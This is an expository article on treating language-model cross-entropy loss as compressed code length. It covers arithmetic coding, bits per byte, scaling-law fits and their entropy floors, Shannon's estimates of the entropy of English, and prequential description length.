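# The compression view of language-model loss and scaling laws

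## Cross-entropy loss as code length

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Developers train it to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it, by reducing its cross-entropy loss. In information theory, this loss is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text exactly with a code built from the model's predictions.

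The compression view of language models starts from the equivalence of loss and code length. Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as parameters, training text and computing power increase. On the compression view, these formulas describe how the code for human writing gets shorter. Some researchers also treat a shorter code as evidence of more general intelligence. Loss and code length can be proved equivalent mathematically, but the inference to intelligence can't be proved that way.

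### The price of a token

Take a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N. Before each token the model produces a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary, adding up to 1. The loss uses only the entry for the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero if a model assigns probability 1 to every token that occurs, and infinite if it assigns probability 0 to any of them. Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is about 1.443 bits.

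The logarithm arises because codewords must share a fixed set of binary strings. No codeword may begin with another, or the reader could not tell where one ends and the next begins. A codeword of k binary digits therefore uses up 1/2ᵏ of all binary strings, since no other codeword can start with those digits. The average code length is shortest when each token's share equals its probability p, and setting 1/2ᵏ = p gives k = −log₂ p. Because the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a short codeword for one token means longer ones for others, and no lossless compressor can shorten every file.

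The loss on an outcome equals the number of nats or bits needed to encode it with the model's distribution as the coding scheme (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, encoding them takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, a loss of 2 bits or 1.386 nats per token. A model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 encodes them in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits.

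### Arithmetic coding, step by step

A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits to encode, but a codeword can't be shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by assigning one codeword to the whole message instead of one to each token.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides the interval among all tokens in the vocabulary, in an agreed order, giving each a slice as wide as its probability, and keeps the slice of the token that came. Then it asks the model for the next list of probabilities and divides that slice in the same way. Let the three tokens of the 6-bit example be "the", "cat" and "sat", and let the tokens that stand before each of them in the agreed order have the total probability in the third column:

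| Token | Its probability | Probability of tokens before it in the order | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| sat | 1/8 | 1/4 | 18/64 to 19/64 | 1/64 |

The final width is the product of the three probabilities, 1/64. Every binary fraction that begins with the digits 010010 lies between 18/64 and 19/64, so the encoder sends those six digits.

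The decoder runs the same model. It reads 010010 as 18/64, or 0.28125, and divides the interval from 0 to 1 exactly as the encoder did. The number falls in the slice for "the", so the first token is "the". The decoder gives that token to the model, gets the same second list of probabilities as the encoder, and finds the number in the slice for "cat". Repeating the step gives "sat". The decoder also needs a stopping point, either an agreed length or a special end-of-text token, which adds to the code length like any other token.

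The interval in this example lines up neatly with the binary digits, but intervals usually don't. In an example from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the four letters AIXI end in an interval of width 0.019, which corresponds to 5.7 bits, but the coder sends 7. The overhead stays below two bits for the whole message, however long, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic add a negligible amount. For a book, the total loss in bits and the compressed file size are therefore almost equal. Researchers can work out how well a model compresses from its training loss, without running the coder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes for sound.

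### From nats per token to bits per byte

A loss per token depends on how large the tokens are. The tokenizer, the program that cuts raw text into tokens, differs from model to model, and a longer token carries more text and so tends to cost more. The usual remedy is to divide the total code length by the number of bytes in the raw text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a loss in nats:

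bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

Suppose Model A's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.0 nats per token. The total is 500 nats, or about 721 bits, which is 0.721 bits per byte. Model B's tokenizer splits the same passage into 200 tokens, and its loss is 2.4 nats per token. Its total is 480 nats, or about 692 bits, which is 0.692 bits per byte. Model B's loss per token is 20% higher, but it encodes the passage in fewer bits. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) notes that perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, is likewise biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

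Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it tokenizer-independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this on untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Such a model needs log₂ V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size. A larger V increases the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. The tokenizer matters because it is itself built from data, so common strings get their own tokens and ordinary text takes fewer bits even before the model is trained. Bits per byte is thus a correct code length for a tokenizer and a model taken together. It is also unreliable for comparing languages, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues, because different scripts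 need different numbers of bytes for the same content.

### Entropy plus divergence

How low can the loss go? Let P be the true probabilities with which some source produces its outcomes, and Q the model's. The average cost is the cross-entropy H(P, Q) = −Σ P log₂ Q. Adding and subtracting Σ P log₂ P splits it in two:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P log₂ P + Σ P log₂ (P/Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source. D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence, the extra code length that results when the model's probabilities differ from the source's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. (The logarithm is concave, so the average of log₂(Q/P) under P cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of Q/P, which is at most log₂ 1 = 0.) This justifies the budget rule above, since any split of the budget that departs from the true probabilities gives a longer average code. It also gives one half of Shannon's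 1948 source coding theorem, that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip. A model that assigns heads a probability of 80% uses 0.9 × 0.322 + 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.522 bits per flip, of which 0.053 is divergence. A model that assigns 50% uses 1 bit, the same as storing the flips raw. Overconfidence also lengthens the code. A model that assigns 99% uses 0.677 bits, more than the one that assigns 80%. A model that reverses the bias and assigns 10% uses about 3 bits, so its compressed file is about three times the size of the original.

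For the coin, we know both the entropy and the divergence, but for text we can measure only their sum, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Researchers often interpret the constant floor in a fitted scaling law as the entropy. An experiment can still show that part of a model's loss was divergence. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text written by language models, then gave the compressing model small add-on sets of weights tuned to the domain of the text. This shortened the code by about half. The entropy of the source had not changed, so at least that much of the original code length must have been divergence.

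### Text, images and sound

In the best-known demonstration of this, Delétang and colleagues in 2023 used Chinchilla 70B with arithmetic coding to compress one gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, images and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B is a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They compared it with the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC. The rates below are compressed size as a percentage of raw size, so lower is better, and they exclude the size of the model.

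| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |

These numbers come from the results table in the second version of the paper. Its abstract gives lower numbers for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on audio.

Chinchilla was at a disadvantage because it compressed the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, without access to earlier pieces, while the other compressors in the table could use data from much further back. When gzip was limited to the same short pieces, its rate on text worsened to 48.1%. Chinchilla also received the images and sound as text characters that hold only seven of each byte's eight bits. The eighth bit was stored uncompressed, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points of both the model's 48.0% on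 images and its 21.0% on sound.

The specialised formats were also at a disadvantage. The images were small grayscale patches, and the audio had one byte per sample instead of the usual two. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, slightly beat PNG on the images and FLAC on the audio, which suggests that the data did not suit those formats well. So the result is better read as evidence that a model trained on text can pick up the statistics of unfamiliar data from a couple of thousand bytes than as a win over PNG and FLAC on data that suits them. A much smaller model that the team trained only on Wikipedia could not do this. With 3.2 million parameters, it compressed text to 17.0% of its raw size but, like the coin model with the bias backwards, made other data longer, expanding the images to 215.8%.

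Memorisation may have affected the text figure, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and so may have contained some of the test text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reduces that risk by collecting newly published writing for each round of tests. On text from July 2026, Gemma-4-31B, the best overall of the 25 models in the paper's main results, reached 6.98% on English encyclopedia articles, 7.46% on news and 9.17% on fiction. The test texts differ, so these rates do not measure progress since Chinchilla. But they make it hard to attribute low rates to memorised test text alone, and the model is less than half Chinchilla's size.

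### What the theorem covers

Prediction and lossless compression are provably interchangeable. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Any compressor can be turned into a predictor by appending each possible next symbol to the text so far and measuring how many bits it adds to the compressed length. A symbol that adds k bits gets a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip and used it to continue a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords. It produced strings of jumbled letters, while Chinchilla produced grammatical sentences. Looking only one byte ahead puts gzip at a disadvantage, which explains part of the gap, but the researchers also point out that theory offers no strong guarantee that good compression leads to good samples. Chinchilla compressed image data better than PNG, yet its continuations of images were incoherent, though less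 noisy than gzip's.

The theorem concerns the total number of bits, regardless of what they encode, so it does not establish that compression amounts to understanding. Schaeffer and Koyejo make this exact for multiple-choice questions. The code length of a right answer is the sum of three parts: the bits needed to specify that the answer is one of the listed options, the bits needed to specify the right option, and the bits needed to specify its wording. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In their test on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, untrained models scored 22.95% at every vocabulary size, while the code length of the correct option letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte. They conjecture that intelligence is the ability to tell right continuations from plausible wrong ones, and that compression tracks it only when a model is already close to the true distribution.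 Untrained models are an extreme case, and the link between code length and ability in trained models has to be tested by experiment.

### The receiver's copy of the model

Every code length above assumes that the receiver can make the same predictions as the sender. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a subject to guess a passage letter by letter, and wrote a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each wrong one. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon observed that the resulting line held the same information as the passage, provided that the reader had an "identical twin" of the subject who would make the same guesses.

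The receiver can use a copy of the language model's weights, but the copy must also compute the same probabilities as the sender's model. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, point out that graphics processors on different machines may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A tiny difference in one probability can make the decoder pick a wrong token, which changes the context for every later token and ruins the rest of the message. Their coding method tolerates small mismatches but uses some extra bits. It still requires the receiver to have the model before the message arrives, and the loss doesn't count the bits needed to send the model.

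## Scaling laws as compression curves, and the entropy floor

Because loss is code length, a scaling law fitted to the losses of smaller models also predicts how many bits a larger model will need to encode a text, before anyone trains it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted three such laws to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters that used the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. Each law applies when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful.

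| Scarce resource | Loss in nats per token | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | code 5% shorter |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | code 6% shorter |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | code 3% shorter |

The unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Under a power law, each doubling shortens the code by the same percentage, whatever the starting point. A hundred times more compute, divided well between model size and data, would shorten it by 21%. The exponents are informative, but the large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

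If these formulas held without limit, the loss would approach zero and a large enough model could store any book in almost no bits. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they wrote that the trends must level off because natural language has non-zero entropy. Their formulas also contradict each other at large scale. They estimated that compute-efficient training needs data that grows only slowly with compute, so the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for that much text. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that the loss at the crossing might roughly estimate the entropy per token, but warned that the numbers were highly uncertain. They thought the crossing was many orders of magnitude away, but two years later DeepMind trained Chinchilla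 with about 6,800 petaflop/s-days, about two-thirds of the compute at the estimated crossing.

### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

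Each term is in nats per token. E is the code length under an ideal model of the text, and Hoffmann and colleagues write that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra length from having only N parameters, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra length from training on only D tokens, for a limited number of steps.

The paper prints rounded constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise ones in its source files: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

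L = 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 ≈ 1.921 nats per token

About 0.227 nats of this is reducible, and the shortage of data accounts for more of it than the shortage of parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so ten times more of both takes 100 times the compute. The formula then gives

L = 1.6934 + 0.0390 + 0.0738 ≈ 1.806 nats per token

A text of a million tokens would take about 346 kilobytes in the first case and 326 in the second, and the floor is 305. The whole code gets 6% shorter, while the part above the floor halves, from 41 kilobytes to 20. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part again but save only 10 more kilobytes. The halving depends much more on the value of E than the 6% does.

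### Reading the floor as entropy

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had already fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models of images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking part as the KL divergence. Any model's loss is the sum of those two quantities, so the interpretation is correct if the divergence goes to zero as scale grows. They explicitly assume that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the source exactly. If that is false, the constant also includes divergence that no transformer can remove, so it is higher than the entropy. The interpretation also requires the fitted curve to keep its shape far beyond the largest model tested. If it doesn't, the entropy estimate could be too high or too low.

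This reading is most convincing where models come close to the floor. For photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, the fit against model size gave a floor of 3.12 nats per token and the fit against compute gave 3.13. Each image has 192 tokens, so the floor is about 600 nats per image, and billion-parameter models came within a few nats of it. The two fits agreed less well for mathematics problems, giving 0.28 and 0.14, although a training setting may have distorted the second figure. For language, the losses of GPT-3 models, the largest then available, still followed a plain power law, and Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not yet meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language.

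### How well the data fix the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues did report a floor for language, but it lies below the losses they measured. The colour scale on their plot of losses starts at 2.00 nats, and E is the value the curve approaches when N and D are infinite. Besiroglu and colleagues read 240 data points off that plot and fitted the formula again. Both sets of constants can go through the same worked example:

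| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E, nats per token | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with ten times more of both | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| Reduction in code length | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Reducible share of the code before the increase | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The refitted floor is higher than 1.806, the loss that the original constants predict for the larger run. If the refit is right, no amount of scaling along this curve would reach that loss.

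The refit is more credible than the original fit. The original fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, which a lead author of the Hoffmann paper confirmed. The original constants also imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The refit's estimate of E has a standard error of only 0.03, but its estimate of B is much less certain, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

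Those standard errors don't account for uncertainty in the parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three plausible ways to count the parameters in the Hoffmann models. The counts differ by up to 15.2%, but the estimate of E barely changed between them. It changed more, ranging from 1.565 to 1.897, when they added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters for every model, as might happen if a researcher wrongly included or left out the vocabulary parameters. This is a severe test, because the largest of these errors, about 40 million parameters, is nearly the size of the smallest model.

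A more basic difficulty is that very different constants can fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the five-constant formula to four sets of real training runs, including the Hoffmann data. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Some of the spread arises because the standard method missed the best fit, leaving fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. That can't be the whole explanation, because on artificial data two fits within 1% of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

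In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula described the Hoffmann data well when fitted to all of it. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much, its predictions got worse. Because the predictions already worsen within a factor of 50, the formula is weak evidence about what happens at infinite scale.

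### What moves the floor

Even a perfectly measured E would apply only to one corpus, one tokenizer and one context length. Hoffmann's 1.69 nats per token is close to Kaplan's conjectured 1.7 but does not confirm it, because the two teams used different text and their tokenizers had vocabularies of 32,168 and 50,257, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. For Henighan and colleagues' photographs, the floor per token likewise depended on resolution, falling from 3.12 nats at 8 × 8 pixels to 2.20 at 32 × 32.

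The effect of the corpus is clearest in Uncheatable Eval, the test on newly published text. Tan and colleagues fitted the compression rates of 80 models with a power law in parameter count plus a constant, separately for each kind of text:

| Text | Exponent | Fitted floor, % of raw size | Floor, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −0.317 | 4.04 | 0.32 |
| Scientific papers | −0.309 | 5.54 | 0.44 |
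| Encyclopedia articles | −0.293 | 5.76 | 0.46 |
| News | −0.214 | 6.12 | 0.49 |
| English fiction | −0.146 | 6.00 | 0.48 |

Doubling the parameter count removes about 20% of the reducible part for code and less than 10% for fiction. By these fits, a model gets within one percentage point of the code floor at about 37 billion parameters, close to the size of the largest models tested. Getting that close to the fiction floor would take about 160 trillion parameters. The fiction floor is therefore almost entirely extrapolated, so its closeness to the news floor is little evidence that the true floors are similar.

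The exponents also depend on which models are in the sample. When the team kept only the best model at each size, the exponent for fiction went from −0.146 to −0.244, and the one for encyclopedia articles went from −0.293 to −0.575. The 80 models come from many developers and were trained on different data. The formula has no term for the amount of training data, so it can't separate the effects of size and training the way Hoffmann's controlled runs can.

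Context length matters because a model that sees only the last n tokens can't do better than the entropy of the next token given those n. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated that this entropy approaches its limit as n^−γ, with γ about 0.325 for simple machine-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They used this to derive the exponent of the data-scaling law in three steps:

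1. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−δ, where δ is another exponent that they measured from the text.
2. In a training set of P tokens, sampling noise is of order 1/√P. The model can learn only from correlations stronger than the noise, so the useful context reaches back to about n = P^(1/2δ).
3. Putting that distance into the entropy curve gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/2δ).

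The predicted slope closely fit the losses of small transformers that the team trained from scratch. The derivation assumes models quickly learn to use the context within reach, so more training text shortens the code mainly by letting the model draw on words further back.

### The entropy of English

Shannon's guessing game estimates the entropy of English without a scaling law. In a second version of the 1951 experiment, the subject kept guessing each letter until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He calculated from how often the subject needed one guess, two guesses and so on that the entropy is between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 or so letters.

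Current tokenizers typically average four to five characters per token on English text. At that rate, Hoffmann's original floor of 2.44 bits per token equals 0.49 to 0.61 bits per character, and the refit's floor equals 0.52 to 0.66. Both are around the bottom of Shannon's range.

Working codes are already about that short. On text from July 2026, Gemma-4-31B compresses English encyclopedia articles to 0.56 bits per byte, news to 0.60 and fiction to 0.73. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cite 0.54 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on excerpts from a large mixed corpus. These figures are upper bounds on the entropy of the text, which may be lower by an unknown amount. Badger and Neligeorge think that estimating entropy accurately with ordinary language models is computationally infeasible at present.

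Shannon thought that the entropy levelled off at about 100 letters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated his guessing game with four language models and up to about 10,000 characters of context. On web text, the code lengths fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts tested. On poems, they did seem to level off. The researchers also counted pairs of characters directly, without a model, and found weak correlations across thousands of characters, so the long-range structure is in the text itself.

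Their curve is consistent with Wolfgang Hilberg's conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as the context grows without limit. It doesn't prove the conjecture, because a slow decline over a finite range could still end in a plateau above zero. If Hilberg was right, the floor in a scaling law exists only because the context window is finite, and a longer window would lower it.

### Which part of the loss follows the power law

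Shannon's count of guesses has a close relative in Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference. They record the rank of each correct token in the model's list of candidates and split the loss exactly into three parts:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy is the entropy of the ranks, which equals the average code length if the sender transmits only ranks, using one fixed code for the whole text. Self-alignment is a KL divergence that measures how far the model's typical probability for each rank differs from that rank's frequency. Confidence usually shortens the code, because the model's predictions are more confident for some tokens than others and its code can adjust at each token, which a fixed code for ranks can't do.

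Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of nearly 1 for half the tokens, and for the other half splits the probability almost equally between the correct token and one other. Its loss is about 0.5 bits per token. The correct token ranks first three-quarters of the time and second the rest, so the error-entropy is 0.81 bits. Self-alignment adds 0.06 bits and confidence subtracts 0.37, which gives the loss of 0.5.

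From a study of 32 models, Yan and colleagues conclude that only error-entropy follows a robust power law in model size, though it fits only modestly better than the loss itself. When all the models are pooled, a power law explains 90% of the variation in error-entropy on web text and 87% of the variation in the loss. The figures are 86% and 84% on Wikipedia, and 72% and 67% on computer code. For the other two parts of the loss, a power law explains at most 36% of the variation in the pooled data. The pattern is less consistent within single model families. On web text, the loss fits better than error-entropy for the Pythia models, and a power law explains 94% of the variation in confidence, one of the other two parts, for the GPT-2 models.

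Yan and colleagues propose that their result explains why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. As error-entropy shrinks, the parts of the loss that do not scale make up more of the total. A constant floor would produce the same slowing, and how well a power law fits each part does not show which explanation is right.

### Text that only looks random

The entropy of a source is the lowest expected loss that a predictor with unlimited computing power could reach, but real models may be unable to get near it. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that can expand a random 256-bit seed into a billion-bit string. The string has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines every bit. Yet under standard assumptions, no fast program can guess the next bit of a good generator's output noticeably better than chance.

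A language model trained on such strings, each from a fresh seed, would need about one bit for every bit of text at any practical size. Its scaling curve would be flat, and the fitted floor would be about four million times the true entropy. Almost all of the code length would be KL divergence, although it would look irreducible. Henighan and colleagues' assumption could still hold, because an infinitely large model could check all 2²⁵⁶ seeds against the start of the string and predict the rest. Curves measured at practical sizes would not show this.

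Ordinary writing can contain milder cases. Suppose a page gives a 2,048-bit number followed by its two prime factors, each about 1,024 bits long. The factors add no entropy, because the number determines them, but a model that can't factor it needs about 1,024 extra bits to encode the first one. If the page gives the factors first, a model that can multiply needs almost no extra bits to encode the product. A predictor with unlimited compute would need the same number of bits for either order.

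## Counting the model: prequential description length

The code lengths so far don't include the model, which can make any compressor look good. For example, someone could build a "model" that contains the whole text of a book and gives it probability 1. The loss on that book would be zero and the compressed file empty, but the receiver would need the model, which contains the book, to decode it. The same objection applies to language models, because their weights take up far more space than most of the texts they encode.

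### Paying for the weights

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, meets the objection by charging for the model. It prefers whichever model gives the shortest description of the model and the data together. The most direct way to apply it is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the parameters θ first and then the text encoded with them:

two-part code length = L(θ) − log₂ p_θ(x₁, …, x_N)

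L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the parameters, and the second term is the model's total loss on the text in bits. The model that stores the book in its parameters gains nothing under this rule, because the bits it saves in the second term are added to the first.

Delétang and colleagues also calculated two-part rates for their gigabyte of Wikipedia, charging two bytes per parameter. The rates are again percentages of the raw size:

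| Compressor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Chinchilla's weights take 140 GB, so counting them makes the compressed form of one gigabyte of data 140 times larger than the original, and the tiny transformer compresses better. Ordinary compressors don't shrink weights much. Gzip reduced those of a 38-million-parameter model only to 92.2% of their original size.

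The size of the weights is fixed, however, so they matter less as the text gets longer. If the rates in the table held for any amount of similar text, Chinchilla would beat raw storage beyond about 153 GB, LZMA2 beyond about 950 GB and the small transformer beyond about 1.6 terabytes. Chinchilla was trained on several terabytes of text.

Even so, counting 16 bits per parameter probably overestimates the model's description length. This code would also use 140 GB for a freshly initialised network with 70 billion parameters, although a short program and a random seed can reproduce that network exactly. The code's length depends on the number of parameters, not on how much the network has learned.

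### Training on both sides

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the approach in 1984. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed. They then repeat four steps:

1. The sender encodes the next piece of text with the current network's predictions.
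2. The receiver, whose network makes the same predictions, decodes it.
3. Both train their networks on that piece, using the same update.
4. The two networks are still identical, so the sender can encode the next piece with the improved predictions.

At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The message length is

L_preq = −Σ log₂ p_θᵢ₋₁(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters after training on the first i − 1 pieces. Each term is a loss that the training program computes anyway, just before it updates the network on that piece. The prequential code length is therefore the area under the training-loss curve, plus a small fixed cost for the program and its settings.

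For example, suppose a learner predicts coin flips, setting the probability of heads to (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), and the coin gives seven heads and then a tail. The seven heads get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, and the tail gets 1/9. The product is 1/72, so the code takes 6.17 bits without sending the coin's bias, compared with 8 bits for the raw flips.

### Compressing labels

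Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared these codes on image classification. The receiver already has the images, and the sender transmits only their labels. They used the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set and the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each set has ten classes, so a label costs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits without a model. The table gives total lengths in thousands of bits (kbits), including the cost of the model:

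| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

Two-part codes make the networks look like terrible explanations of the labels, but the prequential code uses the same kind of network to shorten the encoded MNIST labels by 98% and the encoded CIFAR-10 labels by 73%. A poor two-part result may therefore come from an inefficient way of describing the network, and a large parameter count does not rule out a short description.

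A variational code describes each weight only as precisely as necessary. Its length is KL(β‖α) plus the expected loss, where α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance and β is the distribution that training produces. Variational training minimises this sum, yet it produced codes two to five times as long as the prequential ones. (The variational code length for MNIST is 22.2 kbits in the paper's table and 24.1 in its text, but the difference matters little here.) Blier and Ollivier could not say why the codes were so long. The distributions they allowed for β may have been too simple, or the training may have missed the best one.

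A prequential code is short only if the network accurately predicts examples it has not yet seen, so memorising earlier ones does not shorten the code. For example, image classifiers can learn to reproduce random labels on their training images with 100% accuracy, but no code can shorten such labels appreciably, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sets of labels. For MNIST, fewer than one random labelling in a million can be shortened by more than 21 of its 199,000 bits.

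The method also has a weakness, known as the catch-up phenomenon. A large network may overfit the first few examples and then predict the next ones worse than chance, which makes the total code longer. The best CIFAR-10 network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but its total code length only fell below the uniform code's after 5,000. Switching between models along the way reduces the number of extra bits. Even switching between copies of one network trained for different lengths of time shortened the codes.

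### The area above the final loss

Once training is over, the sender could encode the same data again with the finished model, and the second message would normally be shorter. The difference is the prequential regret:

R = L_preq − L_final = Σ (loss on piece i when it first arrived − final model's loss on piece i)

In the coin example, the final learner gives heads a probability of 0.8 and would encode the eight flips in 4.58 bits, so the regret is 1.6 bits. When a network sees each piece of text once, the final model's loss on old text is close to its loss on new text, so the regret is roughly the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final value.

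Blier and Ollivier interpret this area as the information that the trained parameters hold about the data. L_preq is the code length of the data for a receiver without the parameters, and L_final is the code length for a receiver who has them. This interpretation makes sense in simple cases. The area is zero for random text, because the loss curve stays flat, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss drops at once. It is large only when a network keeps learning from the data for a long time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the area as a rough estimate of the learnable structure in a dataset, which they suggest may predict how well training on it transfers to other tasks.

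The regret depends on which loss is subtracted. A network that has memorised random labels has a final training loss near zero, so subtracting that loss leaves a regret of at least the full length of the labels. This is a reasonable measure of what the weights store, but none of the stored information helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the final model's loss on held-out test data, which gives a value near zero for random labels.

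### Is it really the size of the model?

Nobody can rebuild the weights from a message of R bits, because the prequential code uses all its bits to encode data. Subtracting L_final from L_preq relies on an identity about the shortest possible programs. Up to a small error, the shortest description of a model equals the shortest description of the model and data together, minus the shortest description of the data given the model. As Finzi and colleagues point out, L_preq and L_final are only upper bounds on the two lengths being subtracted, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. Suppose the true lengths are 100 and 90 bits, so the model takes 10. Measured lengths of 102 and 99 would give 3 bits, and measured lengths of 110 and 91 would give 19.

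Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the reading holds under a condition. They consider the distribution of final parameters that training would produce if the inputs were fixed and the labels were redrawn from the source. If training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the average code length of the parameters under that distribution. If training is random, the expected regret is at least the information that the parameters carry about the labels.

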